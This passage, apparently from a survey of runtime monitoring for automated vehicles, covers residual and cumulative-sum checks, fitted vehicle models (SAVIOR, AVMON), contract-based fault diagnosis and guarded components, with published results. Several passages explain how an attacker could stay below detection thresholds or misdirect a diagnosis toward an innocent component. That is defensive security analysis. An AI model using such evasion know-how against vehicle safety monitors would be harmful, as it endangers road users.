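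Ishii's proof applies to the real controller when these conditions hold. Ishii adapted a model of a ground robot that Rose Bohrer and colleagues published in 2019, and proved its properties again in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine control steps with continuous motion.

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates monitors for such conditions from a proved model. Ishii used the same idea but wrote the monitor by hand.

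Ishii checked recordings from 163 simulated routes in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. The program divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending at a target. Changing the tolerances shows how accurate the controller is. In each pair of results below, the first is from Autoware's simple simulator and the second is from AWSIM, which is more detailed.

| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Conditions held and car reached target | Condition broken but car reached target |
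|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 63.9% / 43.7% | 6.6% / 3.8% |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 70.4% / 66.5% | 3.0% / 2.8% |
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 83.9% / 77.3% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 84.6% / 77.7% | 4.5% / 6.4% |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 84.9% / 80.7% | 1.8% / 2.3% |

With tight tolerances, the car often misses the target as defined. With a very loose speed tolerance, it reaches the target more often but also breaks the conditions more often on the way. Ishii concludes that the controller is accurate to about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

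These recorded simulation runs included no attacks, so any violation would have been a false alarm for an attack monitor. With limits of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car failed at least one condition in 16% of stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. One cause was the controller's acceleration commands, which sometimes reached 2.5 m/s² in either direction, beyond the limit of 1.5 m/s². An emergency stop would also exceed that limit. The conditions would need much wider limits before they could serve as an alarm on the road.

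Ishii considered the check fast enough to run while the car drives, but left running it that way for later work. A version for detecting attacks would also need a different source for the target point. Ishii changed the controller to publish its own target, and a hijacked controller could publish one that matched its false command. The monitor should instead choose the target from planning's message, using the trajectory that control had when it computed the command.

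### Residuals and the cumulative sum

To check the motion contract, the monitor puts the command into the bicycle model and compares the prediction with the sensor readings. The residual, r, is the measured value minus the predicted value. If the model predicts a yaw rate of 0.268 rad/s, as above, but the gyroscope measures only 0.10 rad/s, the residual is −0.168 rad/s.

A car with its wheels at 0.019 radians would turn at the measured rate, so an attacker may have replaced the steering command. But a spoofed gyroscope or an icy road could produce the same residual, since the motion contract assumes genuine sensors and normal road grip.

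Bumps, gusts of wind and sensor noise cause residuals all the time. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever a single residual exceeded a limit, the limit would have to be higher than the worst harmless jolt, and smaller but persistent errors would go unnoticed. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this. It is the running sum that LD3 uses for lane position, and the statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in industry. For the yaw rate, too, the monitor computes

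S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

after each sample, with an allowance b and an alarm threshold τ.

With b = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the residual in the example adds 0.168 − 0.05 = 0.118 to S at every sample. Starting from zero, S rises to 0.118, 0.236, 0.354, 0.472 and 0.590, so it passes τ and triggers the alarm at the fifth sample. At 33 samples a second, the detection delay is about 0.15 seconds, during which the car moves only about 3 centimetres sideways from its predicted path.

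If a single jolt instead raises one residual to 0.4, S jumps to 0.35. If the residuals then return to 0.01, S falls by 0.04 at each sample and is back at zero after nine samples.

The detection delay depends on how far the residual exceeds b:

| Constant residual | Added to S per sample | Alarm at sample | Delay at 33 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.168 rad/s | 0.118 | 5 | 0.15 s |
| 0.10 rad/s | 0.05 | 11 | 0.33 s |
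| 0.06 rad/s | 0.01 | 51 | 1.5 s |
| 0.05 rad/s or less | 0 | never | no alarm |

The last row applies equally to harmless errors and to an attacker who keeps the residual at or below b. Engineers want a small b, but the accuracy of the model limits how small it can be. If tyre slip reduces the yaw rate in the example by a fifth, the residual is 0.054, just above b. In a long bend, S would then exceed the threshold after about four seconds, even without an attack.

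Steering delay also causes errors, because the bicycle model predicts a turn as soon as the command changes, while a real steering motor needs time to move the wheels. If the command jumps from zero to 0.05 radians and the car responds a tenth of a second later, three samples have a residual of 0.268, and S reaches 0.65, which is enough to cause a false alarm. The monitor therefore has to include the steering delay in its prediction.

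The same check works for braking. If the control command is a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car should be 2 m/s slower after half a second. The model must include the slope of the road, because a 5% descent reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s².

### Models fitted to the vehicle

Delays, overshoot and slip depend on the vehicle's weight, its tyres and the settings of its controller. Engineers can measure how a vehicle responds and fit a model to the data. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this for drones and small ground vehicles in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, and they call the fitted equations control invariants. These are a type of physical invariant, which Akowuah and Kong define as a property that a physical system always has because its state changes according to the laws of physics.

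The method has three steps:

1. The vehicle carries out test missions while a program records the target state, such as the roll angle a drone should have, and the state it actually reaches.
2. A standard technique called system identification fits the numbers in two equations, x_new = A·x + B·u and y = C·x + D·u. Here u is the target, x is the model's internal state, y is the predicted measurement, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The form of the equations comes from textbook models for each type of vehicle, so a few missions provide enough data.
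3. During operation, the monitor computes y at every step and compares it with the sensor reading. It averages the squared differences within a time window, raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, and starts again from zero when the window ends.

Squaring the differences prevents swings to the left from cancelling swings to the right, as the absolute value does in the cumulative sum.

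Choi and colleagues also derive the window and the threshold from the test missions. The window is the longest time by which the model lagged behind or ran ahead of the vehicle, which was 2.6 seconds for the IRIS+ quadrotor. The threshold is the largest error in any window. Unlike the cumulative sum, the windowed sum restarts at fixed times, so the error from an attack that begins shortly before a window ends may have to build up again in the next one.

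The model's input is the target rather than the command to the motors, so the equations describe the controller and the vehicle together. One check therefore covers both the command contract and the motion contract. An attack on a sensor, the motor signals or the controller's settings can make this check fail, but the alarm doesn't show which one was attacked.

In one example, an attacker makes a drone's gyroscope give false readings by playing sound at its resonant frequency. The controller tries to correct a tilt that does not exist, and the drone crashes. During the attack, the reported roll angle swings wildly. The predicted angle changes far less because the monitor computes it from the targets, without using the gyroscope's readings.

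Choi and colleagues applied the method to 11 vehicles, a mix of ground rovers and drones with four or six rotors. It detected all three types of attack they tried: sensor spoofing, forged control signals and altered controller settings. It raised no false alarms in normal operation and added less than 2.3% to the running time. On the IRIS+, detection took much less time than the 2.6-second window.

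Choi and colleagues saw no false alarms partly because of how they set the threshold. No mission used to set it can exceed it, so the result depends on how much the later missions differed from those. They accept that unusual manoeuvres and severe disturbances will cause alarms. A car in city traffic meets a much wider range of situations than a drone flying between waypoints, so the result may not hold for cars.

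Choi and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker than one who has hijacked a component. Their attacker acts from outside the vehicle, cannot reach the control program, and lacks knowledge of at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, the controller's settings or the current manoeuvre. They inserted the monitor into the control program without needing the source code, so an attacker who took over that program could remove the monitor. In a driving stack, a separate monitor could read the same targets and measurements from messages.

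### SAVIOR and AVMON

A model that runs without sensor corrections gradually drifts from the vehicle's actual motion. This matters little for a drone's roll angle, which the controller keeps returning to its target, but errors in predicted position keep growing. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines the cumulative-sum test with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state. The tests covered aerial and ground vehicles, using two popular open-source controllers.

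At each step, a Kalman filter predicts the next state from a model, then moves that prediction part of the way toward the measurement. The fraction of the distance it moves, called the gain, is the prediction's uncertainty divided by the combined uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the model predicts that the car is 100 metres along the road, with an uncertainty of 1, and GPS measures 104 metres, with an uncertainty of 3. The gain is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the new estimate is 101 metres. The attack test uses the residual, which is the full 4-metre difference between the measurement and the prediction.

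The correction keeps errors from accumulating, but it also lets a false reading pull the next prediction toward itself. If the false position moves slowly, the prediction follows and the residual stays small. This may help explain why an adapted version of SAVIOR did little better than chance against FusionRipper in the tests of LD3.

In 2024, Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, in *AVMON*, tried to make the prediction more accurate, so that the monitor could use a lower threshold. AVMON starts from the same kind of filter and adds three parts:

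- **Tuning.** Before deployment, an optimization program searches for the uncertainty values that make the filter's predictions most accurate for this vehicle.
- **Error prediction.** A small neural network estimates the error that the filter will still make, for example in a sharp turn. AVMON subtracts this estimate from the residual.
- **Change detection.** An anomaly score replaces the cumulative sum. It gives more weight to recent residuals than to old ones, and it has no fixed windows in which an attacker could hide.

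On a track with turns, the plain filter's predicted position was wrong by 1.77 metres on average and by up to 8.92 metres. Tuning the filter reduced these errors to 1.06 and 6.46 metres, and using the neural network reduced them to 0.16 and 0.49 metres. On a straight track, the plain filter was already accurate to within 0.16 metres. Most of the improvement therefore comes in turns, where the filter's step-by-step linear approximation is less accurate.

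Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a simulated car in CARLA, on a small remote-controlled car, and on real drone control hardware connected to a flight simulator. They injected the attacks in software, between the sensor modules and the control code. The attacks falsified wheel speed, GPS, gyroscope and other motion data, as well as steering signals and controller settings. During the quadrotor missions, AVMON detected all the GPS, gyroscope and motion-sensor attacks, taking 0.2 seconds on average.

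They also ran SAVIOR on the same tasks:

| Test | Vehicle | AVMON | SAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS shifted by less than 1 m | ground vehicle | detected | missed |
| GPS shifted by 1 to 5 m | ground vehicle | detected | missed |
| GPS shifted by more than 5 m | ground vehicle | detected | detected |
| False-alarm rate when nearly all attacks are detected | quadrotor | below 1% | over 30% |
| Accurate predictions on a fast, winding route | quadrotor | 98.77% | 89.19% |
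| Accurate predictions on a slow, gentle route | quadrotor | 100% | 98.26% |

In tests with a false offset in the sensor data, AVMON detected attacks on average 0.6 seconds faster than SAVIOR, or 0.3 seconds faster without its change detection. A road lane is 3 to 4 metres wide, so an undetected sideways error of just under 5 metres in GPS position can put the car in the wrong lane.

These figures for SAVIOR come from the designers of a rival method, and SAVIOR might do better with other settings. The false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how it is defined. If it is a share of samples, a monitor that updates ten times a second with a 1% rate would still give a false alarm about every ten seconds. The figures for detection delay and false alarms come from a quadrotor, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a full-size car.

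Abdo and colleagues warn that the neural network may become less accurate in conditions missing from its training data. The network also takes sensor readings as input, so an attacker who knew the network could, in principle, look for false readings that make it predict a large error, which AVMON would then subtract from the residual. Abdo and colleagues did test attacks that stay just below the detection threshold, and these pushed the vehicle less far off course with AVMON than with SAVIOR.

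AVMON was also compared with PID-Piper, another learned method. PID-Piper uses a recurrent neural network to predict the controller's output, which makes it a learned form of the command contract. On winding drone routes, 85.0% of PID-Piper's predictions fell within a set limit, compared with 97.7% of AVMON's. The difference was small on gentle routes.

AVMON took about 4 milliseconds per update in a 100-millisecond cycle on the small car's Raspberry Pi 4, so computing time should not be an obstacle in a real vehicle.

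### ADAssure: fixed limits on how the car moves

The simplest motion checks set fixed limits on measured quantities, such as how quickly the heading may change, and use no model of the vehicle. ADAssure, published in 2024 and described again in Roberts's 2025 thesis, derives such limits from recordings of drives with and without attacks.

A mining program first looks for patterns of the form "when X happens, Y follows N steps later". It treats patterns that occur only in the attacked recordings as signs of an attack. Engineers then compare these patterns with plots of the car's motion and write assertions, which are rules that the driving software should never break.

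The simulated recordings, made with an older version of Autoware, show one vehicle overtaking another. Roberts and colleagues injected three attacks. Two shifted the vehicle's reported position by about 0.2 to 1 metre, one sideways and the other along the road. The third delayed position messages by 0.3 to 1 second. They ran each attack 300 times, and the dataset has more than 1,500 runs, including normal ones.

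The attacks made the vehicle turn abruptly, switch repeatedly between possible paths and sometimes hit the other vehicle. Roberts describes three assertions, with thresholds for a slow shuttle bus:

| Quantity | The assertion fails if | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | it changes by more than 15° within a second | abrupt turns in all three simulated attacks |
| Distance, path and steering | the other vehicle is less than 0.5 m away, the shuttle shifts by more than one path, and the steering angle is outside ±20° | erratic overtaking |
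| Speed | it jumps by more than a set amount between two samples | collisions, after which the shuttle accelerated again |

The heading rule is the most useful for early detection. The distance rule can fail only when the vehicles are already within half a metre of each other, and Roberts notes that speed revealed a collision but gave no early warning.

Even the heading rule does not transfer easily to a faster car. The car in the earlier example turns at just over 15 degrees a second in an ordinary bend, so it would break the rule while following its trajectory correctly. Roberts notes that each class of vehicle needs its own thresholds. A residual works better here because the predicted yaw rate rises with speed and steering angle, so a harmless bend adds little to the accumulated difference between predicted and measured yaw rate.

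Roberts used the assertion violations to find weak points in the code during the design phase, and did not run the assertions online as a monitor. Violations of the heading rule led to the localization module, and violations of the distance rule led to the module that evaluates possible trajectories. The jump in speed after a collision revealed that the software had no fallback plan and went back to following its route instead of switching to an emergency mode. The thesis gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay for the assertions.

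ADAssure also used a recording of a real attack, which is rare in this field. A self-driving shuttle lost its position near the port of a capital city because of GPS spoofing that also affected other GPS users nearby. In the log, the mining program found sudden changes in altitude and in the GPS receiver's own estimate of its position error. The shuttle's localization software, which matches LiDAR data to a map, did not detect the problem.

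Roberts argues that the speed assertion could detect such an attack if it used speed computed from successive GPS positions. A false jump in position would cause a spike in that speed, while the wheel sensors would still measure the real speed. The difference between the two speeds is again a residual. The mined dataset for this event shows that a real attack can leave visible traces in the data, but with only 16 records it is too small to show how reliably a monitor would find them.

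## Combining component checks to find the source of a problem

One attack can set off several monitors. If an attacker corrupts the object list, the perception monitor may report that an object jumped, the planning monitor that the trajectory brakes too hard, and the control monitor that the car cannot follow the trajectory. An engineer still has to find out which component caused the reports and whether the car is in danger. This requires component contracts that fit together with a contract for the whole car.

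### When component contracts add up to "no crash"

Suppose the contract for the whole car is that it never drives into a vehicle ahead. The component contracts refine this system contract if they logically imply it, whatever code runs inside the components. Write the system contract as (A, G) and the component contracts as (A₁, G₁) to (Aₙ, Gₙ). Refinement then has two conditions:

1. If all components satisfy their contracts, so does the system: (A₁ ⇒ G₁) and … and (Aₙ ⇒ Gₙ) together imply A ⇒ G.
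2. Every component gets the surroundings it assumes: for each component i, the system assumption A and the contracts of all the other components together imply Aᵢ.

Condition 1 fails if the contracts still allow a crash to happen. Condition 2 fails if a component relies on something that nothing else provides. The two driver-assistance features described earlier broke condition 2, because one cut the engine power that the other assumed it would have.

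Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, worked out such a refinement for a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. They wrote contracts for these parts:

- **The ego vehicle's software as a whole** brakes whenever the car is in danger. Danger means that the car is moving and the gap to a vehicle ahead in its lane is at most v²/(2·4.6) + 1 metres, the same limit as in the braking rule used earlier.
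- **Perception** places every vehicle in the correct lane and within 2 metres of its real position along the road, and never places a vehicle behind the car when it is ahead.
- **Control**, which here includes planning, subtracts 2 metres from the reported gap and brakes if the result means danger.
- **The environment**, meaning the road, the other cars and the laws of physics, ensures that a car with enough room to stop does not crash, and that it still has enough room a moment later if it brakes.

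The proof requires the control contract to subtract 2 metres from the reported distance. At 15 m/s, the danger limit is 25.5 metres. If a van is 25 metres ahead and perception reports it at 27, perception still satisfies its contract. Control subtracts 2 metres, gets 25 and brakes. Without the subtraction, control would compare 27 with 25.5 and not brake. The car as a whole would then violate its contract even though both components satisfied theirs.

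Goyal and colleagues checked the refinement with a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviour of a simplified model. It found a case where the refinement failed. The model advances in one-second steps, and in a single step the car could go from a safe distance to one too short for stopping, skipping the one-metre band where it has to brake. They ruled out such jumps with another environment contract. The proof then took a few seconds, but the guarantee of no crash now depended on other drivers not cutting in too closely.

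### Reading a pattern of violations

Once the contracts refine the system contract, the pattern of passes and failures indicates where to look:

| Observation | Likely meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A component's assumption holds and its guarantee fails | the component is faulty or hijacked, or its contract is too strict | inside the component |
| A component's assumption fails | its input is wrong, and its own behaviour cannot be judged | upstream |
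| A component contract fails and the system contract holds | a fault that has done no harm so far, or a contract that is too strict | the component and the contract |
| All component contracts hold and the system contract fails | the specification is wrong, or its translation into a program is | the contracts and the monitor |

If the proof is correct, the case in the last row cannot occur in the model. So if it occurs on a real or simulated drive, the model or the monitor does not match the car.

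*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) gives each contract one of three values. A contract is "active" if its assumption and guarantee both hold, "fail" if only the assumption holds, and "idle" if the assumption does not hold. A component whose contract is idle may still be faulty, so a hijacked planner that misbehaves only while its input is also wrong would never get the value "fail". An attacker who controls the planner and can also disturb one of its inputs could use this to make perception look like the source of the problem.

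### Contracts and crashes in 288 simulated drives

Goyal and colleagues tried their contracts on InterFuser, a learned driving agent from a public ranking for the CARLA simulator. They defined 144 traffic situations by the positions of two other cars in a three-by-three grid around the ego vehicle at two points in time. For each situation, they used the model checker to try to prove that it could not occur, and the counterexample it returned became the script for a simulation. They simulated each situation in two kinds of weather, which produced 288 recorded drives, or traces. Each trace lasted at least 30 seconds unless a crash ended it early.

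A program checked the traces after the simulations. A single bad moment anywhere in a drive breaks a contract, so Goyal and colleagues also looked separately at the dangerous sequence before each crash, which is the unbroken period of danger that ended when the car hit something.

| Contract | Traces with a violation, of 288 | Crashes with a violation in the dangerous sequence, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
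| System: no crash | 62 | 62 |
| Ego vehicle: brake when in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| Environment: no sudden loss of stopping room | 146 | 0 |
| Environment: braking preserves stopping room | 10 | 0 |
| Environment: enough room means no crash | 2 | 0 |

In 57 of the 62 crashes, the ego vehicle failed to brake when it should have. Both perception and control broke their contracts in 51 of these, perception alone in five and control alone in one. In two other crashes, the vehicle braked as required, but perception alone broke its contract. Checking the contracts therefore pointed to a single component in only eight crashes.

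Perception and control failed at different moments in the 51 crashes. If perception misses a car, control has nothing to brake for and satisfies its contract. Control violates its contract at another moment, when perception reports the car but control does not brake. An engineer would therefore have two separate faults to repair.

To learn more about control, Goyal and colleagues divided it into a planner, which computes how far the car can drive without a collision, and a decision part, which brakes if that distance is too short. In the dangerous sequences, the planner violated its contract in 50 crashes, the decision part violated its contract in 45, and both did in 41. Some of these violations occur because InterFuser is less cautious than Goyal and colleagues think it should be. For example, it may plan a path past a car that is halfway between two lanes, when they argue it should brake.

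The last three crashes belong in the bottom row of the diagnostic table, since neither the ego vehicle's contract nor any of its components' contracts failed. In each, another car changing lanes ran into the ego vehicle from behind and dragged it forward from the side. No corner of the other car was ahead of the ego vehicle, so the contracts did not require it to brake, but the simulator's collision sensor made it look like a frontal crash. The mistake was in translating "crash" from the model to the simulator. Goyal and colleagues conclude that they should count only frontal crashes with no earlier collision.

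Only one crash counted as avoidable, but this result depends heavily on the definition, and a broader one might include more crashes. A crash counted as avoidable if the car still had room to stop at some moment in the dangerous sequence. That sequence starts only when the gap is within one metre of the stopping distance, and a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s covers a metre in 0.07 seconds. The check also ignores vehicles beyond InterFuser's 20-metre detection range, although a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop at the assumed braking rate.

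The zeros for the environment are also weak evidence that other drivers were not to blame. The contract against a sudden loss of stopping room applies only while the car is not yet in danger, so it cannot fail within a dangerous sequence. A car that cut in just before the sequence began would have violated the contract outside it. Over whole traces, this contract failed in about half the drives because other cars cut in too closely.

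For attack detection, the most important result is that 169 of the 288 drives broke the perception contract even though Goyal and colleagues injected no attacks. An attack monitor with this rule would have given a false alarm in each of them. At least 107 of those drives ended without a crash, which is almost half of all the crash-free drives. The study was about debugging, where a harmless perception fault is still useful to find.

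A car on the road could not run these checks as written. The perception contract compares reported positions with ground truth from the simulator, so an onboard monitor would need the indirect checks described earlier. The control check also used the true distance to the nearest car to decide which reported objects to consider.

In a companion paper, *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, the same three researchers, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, extend the scenario generator to several driving agents and specify properties of the whole car rather than of its components. Their monitor also checks whether the other cars behaved as the scenario specified, which helps to distinguish a failed test from a badly staged one. *Runtime Monitor Synthesis for Automotive Software Architectures*, from a different project, is closer to monitoring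 on the road. It generates run-time monitors automatically from the contracts of individual software services and tests them in CARLA with an assistant for driving through construction zones.

### Tracing a failure back to a few statements

A long log may contain many violations unrelated to the failure under investigation. Graebener and colleagues avoid checking them all by using Pacti, an open-source tool that computes a system contract from component contracts.

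In Pacti, a contract is a set of short statements called terms, such as "a is at most 2". When Pacti combines two components, it removes the variables that only pass between them and derives new terms for what remains. Graebener and colleagues extended Pacti to record which component terms contributed to each new one. Once all the components are combined, these records form a graph that links every system guarantee to the component terms it was derived from.

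Their small example has three components. Component 1 guarantees a ≤ 2, and component 2 guarantees b ≤ 3. Component 3 receives a and b, assumes that neither exceeds 5, and guarantees that its output o is no larger than either. Pacti derives the system guarantee o ≤ 2. Suppose a log contains a = 2, b = 7 and o = 3, which breaks that guarantee. The search then runs as follows:

1. The graph connects o ≤ 2 with two component terms, a ≤ 2 and o ≤ a. The term a ≤ 2 holds, but o ≤ a fails, so component 3 comes under suspicion.
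2. One of component 3's assumptions, b ≤ 5, also fails. Its contract is idle, and the search moves upstream.
3. Pacti connects b ≤ 5 with component 2's guarantee b ≤ 3. This guarantee fails although component 2's own input is within its limits, so component 2 is the source.

The log cannot show whether Component 3 is also faulty, because its contract permits any output once b exceeds 5. The method finds all the faulty components only if none of them breaks the assumptions of another faulty one.

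The main example is loosely based on test drives of Alice, a driverless car that Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. As Alice braked for a junction where other cars were already waiting, its LiDAR units tilted toward the ground and stopped detecting them. When the cars reappeared, the software treated them as new arrivals, and Alice drove into the junction ahead of them.

Graebener and colleagues modelled this with contracts for perception, a planner that keeps track of whose turn it is, and a tracker that starts the car moving. One of the 212 system guarantees failed. The graph linked it to 50 of the 656 component terms (7.6%), which lead to the moment when perception did not detect the waiting cars.

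Much of the saving comes from how the example was built. It gives each of the three components 100 additional guarantees, unrelated to the junction, to represent the car's other functions. Over the two modelled time steps, these apparently make up 600 of the 656 terms. The search excluded these unrelated terms, as intended, but still covered 50 of the remaining 56 or so.

The search also needs a complete log, and it starts only after a system guarantee has failed. It therefore misses component faults that don't cause such a failure, including two faults that cancel each other out. Graebener and colleagues did not consider attacks, and a hijacked component could write false values to the log. Engineers could also use the graph before the car goes on the road to identify the internal values a monitor needs for a given system guarantee. They could then record those values outside the components.

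### A guard for each component

*Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searches for the source of a problem while the software runs, then restarts the component responsible. It divides an early version of Autoware into eight components: sensing, data loading, localization, data fusion, object tracking, path planning, motion planning and path following. Each runs in its own partition. The four that handle devices or outside data run in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The other four run in containers, which isolate programs less strictly but use less computing time.

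Every component has a guard outside its partition. The guards do not check contracts on driving messages. They look for signs that a program is misbehaving:

- processor or memory use that exceeds a limit or departs from its past pattern
- a running process that is not on a list of permitted ones
- an unusual pattern of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system
- messages on the CAN bus that arrive too often or do not match Autoware's commands

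The last check resembles a contract, since it compares the car's actuator traffic with what the driving software ordered.

One failed component can make others fail too, so the guards exchange reports before they act. A guard that detects a failure first checks the reports from the guards upstream. If one of them also reports a failure, the guard waits for that upstream component to recover and then checks its own component again. If the problem has disappeared, the upstream failure caused it, and the guard leaves its component running. If the problem remains and everything upstream is healthy, the guard restarts its component or switches to a backup.

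In the tests, Cheng and colleagues replayed sensor data from real roads in Moriyama, Japan, on a workstation. They staged one attack and one fault. In the attack, a program used up the memory available to localization, which delayed its position messages. In the fault, the data fusion component crashed. The guards detected both and switched to a backup. The backup sent its first message an average of 4.64 seconds after the switch began, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 64 metres in that time. Most of the delay came from starting one partition while shutting down another, and Cheng and colleagues expected to reduce it considerably.

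A separate test of how the guards cooperate used simulated failures and an assumed recovery time of 650 milliseconds for a backup that is already running. The guards identified the right components in all five scenarios. When only data fusion failed, all affected components were back to normal after 1.48 seconds. With four failed components, recovery took 2.70 seconds, because components that depend on one another have to recover in turn.

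Isolation raised the average delay of a position message from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds and changed the delays of two larger image messages by less than 5%. Cheng and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and their recovery times leave out the time needed to detect the problem.

An attacker who only falsified data could mislead this scheme. If a hijacked localization component published wrong positions while its processes, memory use and system calls stayed normal, its guard would report no failure. If those positions then caused motion planning to crash, the planner's guard would detect no upstream failure and restart the planner, which would crash again. But the rule for exchanging reports does not depend on how a guard detects failures, so contract violations could also trigger it. A guard with a contract for localization, such as LD3's comparison with the lane markings, could then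 report the wrong positions.

### Errors that fade before they reach the wheels

An engineer can trace a violation upstream toward its cause, but also needs to check downstream, because many errors disappear before they reach the steering and brakes.

In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. Over 30 days, they injected 14,196 errors into 23 programs of Autoware while it drove in CARLA. Some were flipped bits, which cosmic rays can cause, and others were random changes that imitated software bugs. To imitate attacks, they changed the class of a detected object, removed its box, added a large box where there was nothing, or moved the car's position by 5 to 300 metres. They compared the results with 5,000 runs without errors.

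| Part of Autoware | Task | Errors that changed the actuator command |
|---|---|---|
| All seven perception programs | detect, track and predict objects, map free space | 0% |
| ndt_matching | estimates position from LiDAR and a map | 23.4% |
| velocity_set | adapts speed to obstacles and stop lines | 36.3% |
| pure_pursuit | steers toward a point on the path | 17.8% |
| twist_filter | smooths the command | 69.2% |
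| twist_gate | passes on the final command | 80.6% |
| decision_maker | manages the driving state | 100% |

The closer a program is to the end of the chain, the less chance there is that something will absorb its errors. Gan and colleagues found several ways in which this happens:

- **Combining sensors.** Autoware discards a camera box that matches no LiDAR box. Later it adds the raw laser points to the list of boxes, so an object without a box still appears on the planner's map.
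- **Smoothing.** A filter near the end of the chain reduces sudden changes. In one case, it cut an error from 62.1% to 35.4%.
- **Small time steps.** Localization multiplies the speed by a short time interval to update the position, so a wrong speed in one step moves the position only a little.
- **Unused data.** While the car is waiting to start, for example, the software ignores signals that matter only when it is driving.

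They also worked out how errors fade along a chain of programs. They rank each program by whether it passes errors on, weakens them or removes them. On a single path, the program with the strongest effect decides the outcome. If a message takes several paths to the actuators, the path with the weakest protection decides, since the error needs only one way through. For a program whose output goes through N₁, N₂ and N₄ on one path and N₃ and N₄ on another, the protection F is

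F = min(max(F₁, F₂, F₄), max(F₃, F₄)).

BRAUM uses this value to save computing time. It checks outputs strictly where nothing downstream would remove an error, and skips the check where something would. If a value is far from its recent average, BRAUM replaces it or runs the program again. For twist_gate, this reduced the share of errors that reached the actuators from 80.6% to 8.3%. Nearly all the remaining errors there came from BRAUM treating a genuine sudden change, such as an emergency stop, as an error and replacing it with an average.

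Perception may still need a monitor against attacks, despite the 0%. Gan and colleagues corrupted one program at a time, which left the other sources correct, and in the point cloud they moved at most 80 points out of roughly 900 to 4,000. Hong and colleagues emptied the whole point cloud, which made Apollo crash in simulation. The explanation for the 0% also has a gap. Autoware keeps LiDAR boxes that match no camera box, and adding laser points removes nothing, so a false LiDAR box should survive both steps. Yet Gan and colleagues report that no false box affected the actuators, perhaps because of the scenarios they drove.

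An output counts as corrupted only if it lies outside the range of the error-free runs by more than three times the mean. This definition excludes a steering command that is slightly wrong for several seconds, although such a command could take the car out of its lane. It includes a command that is badly wrong for one frame, even if the next commands bring the car back on course. The percentages therefore measure how far errors travel through the software, not how dangerous they are.

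Still, these results and the 107 crash-free traces are good reasons not to treat every violation as an attack in progress. A box that disappears for one frame breaks a strict perception contract, but the driving software is built to tolerate it. A better monitor would record the violation and then check whether it matters for what the car is about to do. The perception monitor PerSyS did this simply, by treating only disagreements about the car's own lane as critical.

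Planning and control can satisfy their contracts on a false object list, so an error may still matter even if no later violations appear. If a van vanishes from the list, the monitor could test whether the plan would change if the van were still there, for example by checking the trajectory against the van's last known position. Harmless violations are also worth keeping in the log, because an attacker may need several attempts, and a component that repeatedly breaks its contract without an obvious cause deserves inspection.

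A monitor can also learn to judge the danger from signals across the whole stack. *EvoEye* (2026) presents one that combines signals from Apollo's modules over time to predict collisions. In CARLA, with the false-positive rate set at 5%, the share of dangerous frames it recognized was higher than the best rival method's by 37.8 percentage points in highway scenarios and 29.8 in urban ones. The median warning came 4.2 seconds ahead in highway scenarios and 2.8 seconds ahead in urban ones. The prediction covers both faults and attacks but does not identify which component is responsible, so it could help decide how urgent an alarm is, while the contracts narrow down where the problem started.

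## Thresholds, false alarms and the response to an alarm

Many violations do no harm, so a monitor needs a threshold for how large a violation must be, or how long it must last, to trigger an alarm. A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one makes the monitor miss attacks or report them late. The best threshold depends on what the car does after an alarm, since a needless log entry does almost no harm but a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. In this section, a false alarm is any alarm raised without an attack, even if a real fault caused it.

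### One property with two thresholds

FORESEEN, an Italian research project led by the University of Pisa, simulated a platoon of three cars driving close together. The two following cars use cooperative adaptive cruise control, which computes their acceleration from the positions, speeds and accelerations that the cars send over a network. FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.2* (2026) presents the results of checking recordings of these simulations against formal properties.

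Each follower has two measurements of the gap in front of it. The cruise control uses the one that comes from the GPS positions the cars report. The other comes from the follower's own radar, which the cruise control does not use and the simulated attacks do not alter.

FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.1* (2026) defines two distance properties that differ only in their threshold. The loose property fires if the gap stays "low" or "critically low" for 20 steps in a row. The strict property fires only if the gap stays "critically low" for that long. A third property fires if the car accelerates hard while it is critically close.

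The sensor attacks add a slow wave, a fast wave or both to the position, speed and acceleration that a car reports. The actuator attacks scale the acceleration that the cruise control requests from car 1, the first follower, or add a constant to it. FORESEEN ran 96 simulations without an attack and 1,056 with one. The table gives the share of simulations in which each property fired for car 1.

| Attack | Loose, GPS | Strict, GPS | Loose, radar | Strict, radar | Accelerates when critically close |
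|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.58% | 1.04% | 39.58% | 1.04% | 0% |
| Car 1's sensors, slow wave | 100% | 91.67% | 37.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Car 1's sensors, fast wave | 42.71% | 0% | 58.33% | 0% | 0% |
| Car 1's sensors, both waves | 100% | 91.67% | 37.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Car 1's acceleration, scaled | 52.08% | 6.25% | 52.08% | 6.25% | 4.17% |
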